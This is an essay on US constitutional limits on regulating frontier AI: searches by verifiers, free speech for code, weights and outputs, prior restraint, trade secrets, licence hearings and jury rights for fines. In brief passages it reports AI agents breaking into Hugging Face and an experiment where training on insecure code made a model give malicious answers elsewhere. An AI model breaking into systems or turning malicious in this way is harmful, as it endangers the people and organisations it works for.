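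Legal compulsion can make a private body's search subject to the Constitution. Federal rules in the 1980s authorised railways to test certain employees for drugs and alcohol, overrode union agreements against testing and gave the government a right to some of the results. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applied to these tests, even when a private railway chose to carry them out. The FRONTIER Act goes further in one respect by requiring a developer to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General can also obtain the report and its supporting materials on request. If a verifier used its powers under the Act to read researchers' private messages, a court would have good reason to treat the search as the government's. The Constitution might then constrain the verifier's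 demand for the messages but not its interpretation of them.

Congress could address this by statute instead of leaving it to the courts. It could make respect for specified rights a condition of every licence, forbid officials to use a verifier to obtain what they could not lawfully demand themselves, and let affected employees sue. The bill's immunity would not prevent such suits, because it covers only losses from a catastrophe.

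## Free speech: model releases, research papers and forced disclosure

The First Amendment forbids Congress from passing any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and Congress cannot waive it when writing an AI statute. Judges first ask whether the amendment covers an activity, and then how good a reason the government needs for restricting it. A rule that singles out a topic or an opinion faces strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A rule whose purpose is unrelated to what people say faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest.

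An AI regulator might restrict source code, model weights, model outputs or research papers, or force developers to disclose information, and free speech law treats each of these differently.

| What the regulator restricts or compels | Do American courts treat it as speech? | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, at least when programmers use it to exchange ideas | Intermediate |
| Model weights | No court appears to have decided | None, or intermediate |
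| Model outputs | Unsettled, though users and readers have a strong claim | Strict, if the rule targets topics or opinions |
| Research papers | Yes | A near-total ban on stopping publication in advance |
| Developers' disclosures | Yes, as compelled speech | Lenient to strict, depending on what the developer must say |

### Code and weights

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which in practice included posting it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one, because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable version of a program, to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court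 never reheard it. The *Bernstein* opinion is therefore not binding, though judges still cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same rules, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers do things. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rule was lawful.

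Judge Cheryl Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the comparison with music because writing a score does not by itself carry out any practical task. The case concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns, which New Jersey forbids anyone to distribute to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Writing for a three-judge panel, she held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas, and judges should consider who sends it to whom and why. Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files expressed. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the amendment covers code. In September Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*,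 reported that the Court had directed New Jersey to respond.

A training program that a researcher posts for colleagues to discuss would probably count as speech under any of these rulings. Requiring a licence to train a large model is different, because it restricts running a program on thousands of chips but leaves everyone free to publish it.

Weights are harder to classify because nobody can read them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether courts would uphold licensing of models and secrecy for AI research. Both men come from organisations that work on AI risk, and another version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point on a topic outside the team's expertise. They argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because engineers do not discuss trillions of numbers one by one. They compare weights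 to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but overstate the precedent when they write that the *Bernstein* court declined to protect it. As Krause points out, that court expressed no opinion on object code, and in 2001 a third appeals court presumed that the amendment covers object code when one programmer sends it to another.

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protection. But a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, quoted in Lawfare, warns that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Under Krause's approach, protection would depend on how the weights are used. Weights that researchers publish so that others can check a paper would have a better claim than the same weights delivered to a company to run its customer service. Defenders of open models could also argue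 that a model is a tool for producing speech, as ink and paper are. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large purchases of newspaper ink and paper.

Whether free speech protection covers model weights may matter less than either side of that dispute assumes. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it still upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did. A rule against releasing weights that can break into computer networks could survive for the same reason. A rule against releasing any model above a computing threshold would be harder to defend, since it would also block harmless models.

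### What models say

The first court to consider whether a model's outputs are speech did not decide the question. A Florida mother had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In 2025 the judge was "not prepared" to call them speech at that early stage, and the case later settled. Lyons, who recounts the case in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), thinks the amendment protects many outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) goes further and accuses the judge of defying law and logic.

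The best argument for protection rests on the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Americans had a right to receive it even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights to assert. On this reasoning, protection does not depend on whether a model has rights of its own. Mark and Scher reach a similar result by treating the model as a tool through which a person speaks.

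They concede that users may have little control over what a model writes. Burning a flag in protest is speech, but dropping one into a fire by accident is not, and a model may similarly write something its user never intended. They still expect courts to protect such text. Their argument is less persuasive for agents that act on their own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by producing text, but the break-in was conduct, just as forging a cheque is fraud even though a cheque consists of words.

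If outputs are speech, a rule against giving instructions for biological weapons singles out a topic and must pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think such a rule could pass, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring evidence of an imminent attack. But the law in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with the listed groups, and the Court stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. A developer that releases a model to the public is not coordinating with anyone. The regulator would have a stronger case if it could show how much the model adds to what an attacker could already find.

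### Forced disclosure

Telling a company what it must publish also regulates its speech. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that California was forcing it to speak and indirectly trying to influence the opinions its models express.

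Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his ruling at length. xAI had relied on a statement that disclosure would expose biased data, but he noted that the statement came from a labour federation supporting the bill and that nothing in the statute was aimed at changing what models say. He also thought consumers could reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

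How strictly judges review such a law depends on what it makes companies say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review. Strict scrutiny is the default, because the state is dictating content. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny. The most lenient test, which most disclosure laws pass, covers commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Bernal was tempted to use the lenient test but chose intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has seldom applied the lenient test outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end but had not shown that it was likely to.

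xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Supporters compare the law to an ingredient label, among them Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. (Whitmer's group filed a brief for California.) The comparison seems fair, and xAI's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

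Frontier safety laws require developers to disclose more than ingredients, including their own assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge that duty using two decisions by the court hearing xAI's appeal. The court blocked another California law, which required online businesses to report how their products might expose children to harmful content, and applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions. It also struck down mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts disagree at least as much about AI catastrophes.

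Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgements. In the hypothetical test of attacks on water utilities, a law could make the developer publish how often amateurs succeeded with and without the model. Making the developer declare that the model is dangerous would be riskier. The regulator can publish that conclusion itself, because the First Amendment does not stop the government from stating its own opinion.

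### Stopping a publication in advance

American judges are most suspicious of prior restraint, an official ban on expression before anyone publishes it. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published a violently antisemitic newspaper in Minneapolis that accused officials of protecting gangsters. A state law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed Near's. The Supreme Court reversed the order, five to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that officials could sue Near if he had libelled them, but the state could not stop him from publishing. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

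The rule protects even the publication of secret information. In 1971 the Court refused, six to three, to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. This is a threshold of the kind described earlier, where a right yields only to very great harm, and the government did not meet it.

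Mark and Scher conclude that a law making AI research secret would face the same obstacle. An official could label a paper "classified", but the government would need a court order to stop a journal from printing it. They wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown any destructive power, so there was no hard evidence to support such an order. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence, but the damage would be hard to call irreparable.

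Judges have stopped a publication on these grounds at least once. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the rule applies as soon as somebody thinks of it, even somebody outside government who has never seen a classified document. The Act lets the government ask a judge to block disclosure.

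In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear policy. They sent a draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained restricted data, and the government sued.

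Cabinet members and the Nobel prizewinner Hans Bethe supported the government. Scientists on the magazine's side answered that a competent physicist could work out the design from published material, including an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the magazine's article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He reasoned that the magazine would lose some of its freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but that wrongly allowing it might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He barred publication in March.

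A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a report containing much of the information in *The Progressive*'s article on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

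The government's experts were right that the article described something real and terrible. They were less reliable on whether a ban would keep it secret, which depended on what was in libraries and what an amateur could work out. Their knowledge of physics helped little with that question, and secrecy rules made it hard for officials to find the answer. Warren's reasoning made the problem worse, because almost any probability of annihilation seems large enough to justify a ban.

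The case does not show that the experts exaggerated the danger. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb, but a country that used it would be unlikely to say so. Building a hydrogen bomb also takes a fission bomb and a large industry, so the article left out the hardest part. An AI agency has a better reason to fear publication, because a method for removing a model's safeguards might need only a rented computer. But with so little equipment needed, many people could also discover the method independently. Before a judge stops a paper, the agency should have to show that attackers could not easily find the same method elsewhere.

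Scientists have sometimes succeeded in keeping research secret without a court order. Mark and Scher describe how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results before the United States built the atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The First Amendment does not prevent AI researchers from making a similar agreement among themselves.

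### A licence for a model, requirement by requirement

Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, because an official might say yes. The Supreme Court set out rules for licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Court unanimously threw out his conviction because the law did not protect people from a slow or mistaken censor. Under the ruling, a censor must decide quickly, prove that the film is unlawful, and either grant the licence or go promptly to a court that will also decide quickly. Mark and Scher add a requirement from other licensing cases that the standards be clear.

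ControlAI's regulator could forbid any network access that it "deemed" unsafe, so developers would not know in advance what was forbidden, and officials could favour their friends. The FRONTIER Act, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, is only slightly clearer. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to a clear standard because it gives figures for deaths and damages, though it does not define "foreseeable".

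**A prompt decision.** In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers who seized obscene pictures 14 days to go to court and gave that court 60 days to finish the case. The American AI Security Act would allow the National Security Agency up to 60 days before any judge is involved. A court might accept this because a model takes longer to examine than a film, but it could not accept a licence application that is never decided. If an AI commission lost its quorum, developers waiting for its approval would have to be allowed to release their models or get a hearing in court. The bills that let a developer release its model when the deadline passes meet this requirement.

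*Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the censor, whereas a system like the FDA's would put it on the developer. Mark and Scher think an approval scheme's built-in procedures would satisfy the courts, but they also want developers to demonstrate safety before training begins. If *Freedman* applies in full, those positions conflict, because the agency would have to prove danger even though the developer holds most of the evidence. Congress could partly solve this by requiring the developer to hand over its test results, while leaving the agency to persuade the judge.

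**Quick court review.** Anthropic's bill sends the government to a federal judge at the start. ControlAI's proposal describes no appeal, so it would fail.

A developer can invoke these rules only if releasing a model is speech and the licence depends on the content of the model's output. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the permits did not depend on the content of anyone's speech. The city still needed adequate standards and had to allow court review. The burden of proof therefore depends largely on whether an AI licence is more like a film board's licence or a park permit.

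### Whether officials would shape what models say

Civil libertarians have good reason to compare an AI regulator to the film board. Models work mostly by producing text, so a test of a model is usually a test of what it writes. Changing one kind of output can also change others. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. They also cite evidence that safety training can worsen a model's political biases. A regulator who demanded safer answers about viruses might therefore unintentionally change what the model says about vaccines or abortion.

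Some governments do intend to control what models say. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he called ideological bias. That order covers only federal purchases, but an official who could withhold a licence would have far more influence, because licensing would affect the models that all customers use. The official would not have to refuse a licence, because a company waiting for approval of its main product will listen to hints about its chatbot's politics or its own. Anthropic already accuses the Pentagon of retaliating against it for its views. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike, but a company has to prove the coercion and be willing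 to sue its regulator.

Supporters of licensing reply that rules can restrict a model's capabilities without regulating its viewpoint. A test of whether a model can break into a water utility gives the same result whether the model is conservative or socialist. A rule against instructions for making a virus restricts a topic, so it may still face strict scrutiny, but it doesn't favor any political view. Bernal's ruling partly supports this reply, because he refused to infer a plan to control opinions from a statute that did not contain one.

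The reply works for hacking, weapons and evading human control, but not for some other abilities that a regulator might want to test. A model that persuades voters unusually well does so by making arguments, and officials cannot easily call that skill dangerous without deciding which beliefs people should not adopt. Misinformation raises the same problem, so the critics of a global AI agency had a point about experts who decide what is false. Congress could avoid much of the danger by listing the capabilities that justify refusing a licence and leaving persuasion off the list. It could also require the agency to publish its tests and record every change it asks a developer to make. A developer that suspected political motives could then show a judge that a rival model with the same scores but different opinions had received a licence.

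## Inspection, trade secrets, hearings and juries

Most of the evidence a regulator needs to persuade a judge about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. Regulators ordinarily collect evidence by inspecting premises and demanding files, and they act on it by revoking licences and imposing fines. Each of these powers raises a different constitutional right. Inspections are subject to the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Demands for trade secrets can raise the Fifth Amendment's requirement that the government pay for private property it takes, and the same amendment's guarantee of due process applies to revoking a licence. Fines can raise the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases.

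### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment covers business premises as well as homes, but inspectors can get a warrant more easily than police can. Since 1967, inspectors have not needed evidence that a particular building breaks the rules, as long as the inspection follows a reasonable plan, such as checking every building in a district. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can arrive by surprise.

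In a "closely regulated" industry, inspectors may not need a warrant. In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), five plainclothes officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars and asked for the owner's licence and the record of vehicles that state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers copied serial numbers, found that he possessed stolen vehicles and arrested him. The Court upheld the search, six to three, on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and searching without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting when, where and what officers may search.

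Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *New York v. Burger*, warned that if the junkyard in that case counted as closely regulated, few businesses would escape the category. By 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices refused to add hotels. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guests' details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. Justice Sotomayor wrote that criminals can use hotels, like almost any business, but that hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous". She held that owners must be able to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty. An officer can still demand the records by subpoena, and can guard them if the owner seems likely to alter them before the hearing.

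An AI laboratory has no long history of government oversight, and most of what its models do is harmless, so for now it resembles a hotel more than a mine. A new statute could change that. *Burger* quotes an earlier mining case in which the Court said it would be absurd if inspectors could never search a nuclear plant without a warrant just because the industry was new. The FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026, would forbid large developers from building or operating a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement. It would also require an annual audit and, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models in internal use. A court could reasonably call these requirements close regulation.

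Inspectors would still have to show that inspections would not work if they required warrants. In *Burger* the Court accepted this because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly. A laboratory can delete a training log even faster, but a statute can require it to keep copies that nobody can alter unnoticed. A warrant would take inspectors a few hours to get, and would make it harder for officials to use inspections to punish a company for its politics. Congress should therefore probably require warrants even if the courts would allow inspections without them. State inspectors may need warrants anyway. New York's highest court rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), which could matter for the RAISE Act.

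The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and does not authorise officials to enter a laboratory. If a court treats the verifiers' demands for records as government searches, the bill has the same flaw as the Los Angeles ordinance, because a developer has no way to object before the penalty for refusal starts to run.

### Checks on cloud customers

Some regulation would affect people who are not developers. Anyone can rent computing power from a cloud provider, so officials may want providers to verify their customers' identities and report those who train large models. Most customers would never build anything dangerous, and they would not take part in the exchange between the regulator and the provider.

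In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden added a requirement that providers report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both requirements. Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, before the department had issued a final rule, but left his own in place. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use advanced American chips over the internet. Such controls would also give providers a reason to identify their customers.

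Limiting these checks to foreigners avoids some constitutional problems, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect a foreigner's property abroad. But a provider has to ask every customer for identification to learn which ones are foreign, so Americans would have to identify themselves too, much like the hotel guests in Los Angeles.

The hotel owners won *Patel*, and their guests were not parties to the case. Google filed a brief on the hotels' side, and a cloud provider could use the ruling to contest a demand for its records. The provider's customers are in a weaker position. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's records of his account, because he had shared the information with the bank. The Court limited that principle in 2018, when it required a warrant for long-term records of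 a mobile phone's location, which can reveal nearly everything about a person's movements. A name and a monthly bill reveal much less, so customers probably couldn't stop a provider from reporting that information.

Customers have a much stronger claim to protection for the code and data they store. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to read emails stored with an internet provider, and the same reasoning should apply to customers' files. Congress could not easily avoid the warrant requirement by making the provider search the files instead, because a search compelled by law can count as a government search.

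A provider could spot the largest training runs from its bills, without reading customers' data. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a customer would need about 25,000 chips for three months to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. A rule that made providers report only customers near the threshold would spare almost everyone else. But a determined customer could split the work between several providers, and the government could detect that only by combining their records.

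### Handing over trade secrets

Developers' files also contain trade secrets, whose value depends on competitors not knowing them. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a product, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. The company sued because the law let the agency publish some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

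The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property and that the government can take it by disclosing it. Whether the government owed compensation in this case depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. The law made no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, it specified how the agency could use and disclose the data, and a company that still applied to sell a pesticide had accepted those terms.

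*Monsanto* seems to let Congress demand almost any secret if it announces its terms beforehand, but later rulings make that less certain. In 2015 the Court refused to apply that reasoning to farmers ordered to surrender part of their raisin crop to the government. It said that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit the government can offer in exchange for property. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette companies' ingredient lists, even though cigarettes are dangerous. A developer would argue that its models are like raisins because companies sold models freely before the licensing law existed. The government's comparison with pesticides would be strongest for a model that had already helped somebody break into a network.

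This dispute matters mainly for publication. If a regulator reads a safety file and keeps it secret, the developer's trade secrets keep their value. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports and supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests, and developers could remove trade secrets from the versions they publish. If an official thought a developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary could inspect the full text privately and decide within 30 days. The bill does not specify what happens after a ruling against the developer. If the Under Secretary then published a genuine trade secret, the developer could point to the bill's promise of confidentiality, as Monsanto did with the law in force from 1972 to 1978.

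Model weights need more protection than files. The FRONTIER Act does not mention them in its list of what a verifier may see, but the list includes "systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. A developer may impose narrowly tailored security rules on verifiers. For the separate annual audit, it may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The same arrangement would suit weights, because a verifier can test a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy. Compensation under *Monsanto* comes after a loss, and it cannot retrieve weights that thieves have copied from a government server. A court might not order compensation at all if officials merely failed to prevent the theft.

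Congress could also follow its 1978 approach to pesticides, when it opened safety data to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. An AI law could announce that the results of tests for dangerous abilities will be public, while weights and training methods will not. Outsiders could then check whether the regulator had taken a bad result seriously.

### A hearing before a company loses its licence

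Due process protects a licence only if the holder is entitled to it. Mark and Scher illustrate this with the case of David Roth. A Wisconsin state university declined to renew his one-year contract in the 1960s, and the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because the contract gave him no claim to a second year. A developer that merely hopes for its first licence is in a similar position, even if it has spent billions on the model. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state when the entitlement begins and to let licences lapse unless developers renew them.

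Short licences could also let a regulator remove a company without a hearing, by waiting for its licence to expire. The Administrative Procedure Act limits this tactic by keeping a licence for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides on renewal, if the holder applies in time. The Act also requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it starts to revoke a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires otherwise.

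How much of a hearing the Constitution requires, and when, depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports, without first letting him argue his case in person. The Court weighed three factors:

1. The importance of the private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong decision, and how much a better procedure would reduce it.
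3. The government's interest, including the cost and delay of the better procedure.

Eldridge lost because the medical reports were fairly reliable and he could get a full hearing afterwards.

Two cases about driving licences, which Mark and Scher also cite, show how much the second factor matters. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident who could not put up money for possible damages. In 1971 the Court held that the state must first consider whether the driver was likely to be at fault. In 1979 it let Massachusetts suspend licences without a prior hearing when drivers refused a breath test, since an officer can easily tell whether someone refused. Revoking an AI licence because the developer locked out inspectors resembles the second case. Revoking it because a model seems dangerous involves a disputed judgement, so a prior hearing would do more good.

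Suppose a regulator wants to revoke the licence of a model already on sale, and a hearing would take 30 days. The hearing would cut the chance of a wrongful revocation from 15% to 5%. A wrongful revocation costs the developer $500 million, so the hearing reduces the expected loss by $50 million. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will contribute to a $10 billion cyberattack during those 30 days. On that estimate, waiting has an expected cost of $100 million, and the regulator should revoke the licence before the hearing. If the true chance is 0.1%, waiting has an expected cost of $10 million, and the hearing should come first. The expected cost of waiting equals the expected savings from the hearing when the chance of an attack is 0.5%.

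The developer can support its $500 million figure with accounts and contracts, but the 1% estimate comes from the regulator's own staff, and judges tend to defer to specialists on such predictions. A faulty test that exaggerates a model's danger can also distort both sides of the calculation, because it makes a wrongful revocation more likely and makes waiting for a hearing look more dangerous. The *Mathews* balancing would then favor skipping the hearing in the cases where the developer most needs one.

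Very large disasters make the problem worse, because a risk too small for any regulator to measure can outweigh the $50 million that the hearing saves. American transport officials value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, 10 million deaths would cost $130 trillion, and a chance of about one in 2.6 million of such a loss would outweigh the savings.

A shorter hearing would often be best. If it took three days and the risk were spread evenly over the month, the expected cost of waiting would fall from $100 million to $10 million, even on the regulator's figures. If a hearing that short reduced the chance of error only to 10%, it would still save $25 million. Somebody outside the regulator's chain of command should conduct it, so that they can question the regulator's 1% figure.

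*Mathews* is a balancing test, so it sets no fixed limit on when a hearing must happen. The Court has been firmer in requiring that one happen. Officials facing an immediate danger may act first, but they must give the owner some form of hearing before the loss of property becomes final.

### Juries and million-dollar daily fines

Until 2024, many agencies could impose fines through their own judges. The Securities and Exchange Commission used this power to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, and his firm $300,000 after accusing him of misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), six Supreme Court justices held that he had a right to a jury, because courts with juries had historically imposed punitive fines and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

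Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that *Jarkesy* threatened more than 200 statutes. Its effect has been narrower so far. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains how the Court limited the ruling on 4 June. The Federal Communications Commission had fined four mobile-phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T. The companies argued that *Jarkesy* barred the fines. Eight justices disagreed, because the commission cannot collect such a fine itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue, and a jury can decide the facts without giving any weight to the commission's findings. Meanwhile, the company pays no interest, and the commission may not hold the unpaid fine against it.

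Daily fines on AI developers can therefore survive a legal challenge if the government has to win in court before it collects them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for withholding records from a verifier, or up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A jury would decide whether the company broke the rule, and the judge could set the amount under a 1987 precedent. Ted Lieu's bill, with fines of up to $20 million a day, would be open to challenge if it let the Department of Homeland Security collect them without a trial.

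Congress might be able to leave out the jury for some violations. *Jarkesy* did not overrule a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers, without a jury, for breaking workplace-safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. A duty to publish a safety framework resembles those rules, while a ban on misleading safety reports looks more like fraud. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* describes a pending case, *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, that may settle how far this "public rights" exception to the jury requirement extends. (Its author works for a legal group that represented supporters of the phone regulator.) Until that case is decided, seeking penalties in court is the safer design.

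AT&T's fine stayed at $57 million however long the company contested it, but a daily penalty keeps growing. A developer that withholds files because it believes a verifier has no right to them, and loses the argument after two years, could owe $730 million for one continuing violation. Few companies would take that risk to contest a doubtful request, and the Court said in *AT&T* that government may not effectively deny a right by making it too costly to use. Congress could let the developer ask a judge to cancel the request within a few days, and stop the daily penalty while a reasonable objection is pending. This would also provide the early review that *Patel* requires.

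Requiring a lawsuit gives the Justice Department more control over enforcement. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the Department may decline to sue even when the agency has found a violation. Congress could let the agency bring its own suits, though after *Slaughter* the President would still control them. It could also let the accused company choose between an agency hearing and a jury. Some developers would prefer the agency, because a trial is expensive and could expose their secrets.

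### Who can complain

Companies can use nearly all of these protections, and ordinary people often cannot.

| Regulator's action | Who can object | Who usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects a laboratory's files | The company | Employees who appear in the files |
| Demands cloud customers' names and bills | The provider | The customers |
| Publishes a developer's trade secrets | The developer | Users of its models |
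| Revokes a licence | The licence-holder | Businesses that depend on the model |
| Seeks a fine | The accused company | Victims who want a larger one |

Employees have some rights of their own. Inspectors need an ordinary criminal warrant or an engineer's consent to search the engineer's home or personal phone. Engineers, unlike companies, may also refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them. That right could matter under the FRONTIER Act, because anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison.

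Under the reasoning of a 1980 Supreme Court decision, businesses that depend on a model could not demand a hearing before the regulator revoked the developer's licence. The case concerned elderly residents of a Philadelphia nursing home who wanted a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval to receive public funds. They said that moving might seriously harm them. The Court held that they had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that had built its systems around a model.

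People a model might harm have even less control over a lenient regulator. The Supreme Court said in 1973 that a private citizen has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

Congress can give people rights that the Constitution does not. Two years after the 1976 ruling on bank records, it passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally requires federal officials to notify a bank's customer and give them time to object before obtaining their records. An AI law could give cloud customers the same right, and let officials delay the notice if a judge agrees that giving it would help a suspect escape.

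## Emergency orders to stop a model

Officials who believe a model is about to cause a disaster will not want to wait even a few days for a hearing. Within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department in June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer in the world.

### The June suspension

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells security agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose "trusted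 partners", who get the model before the public does.

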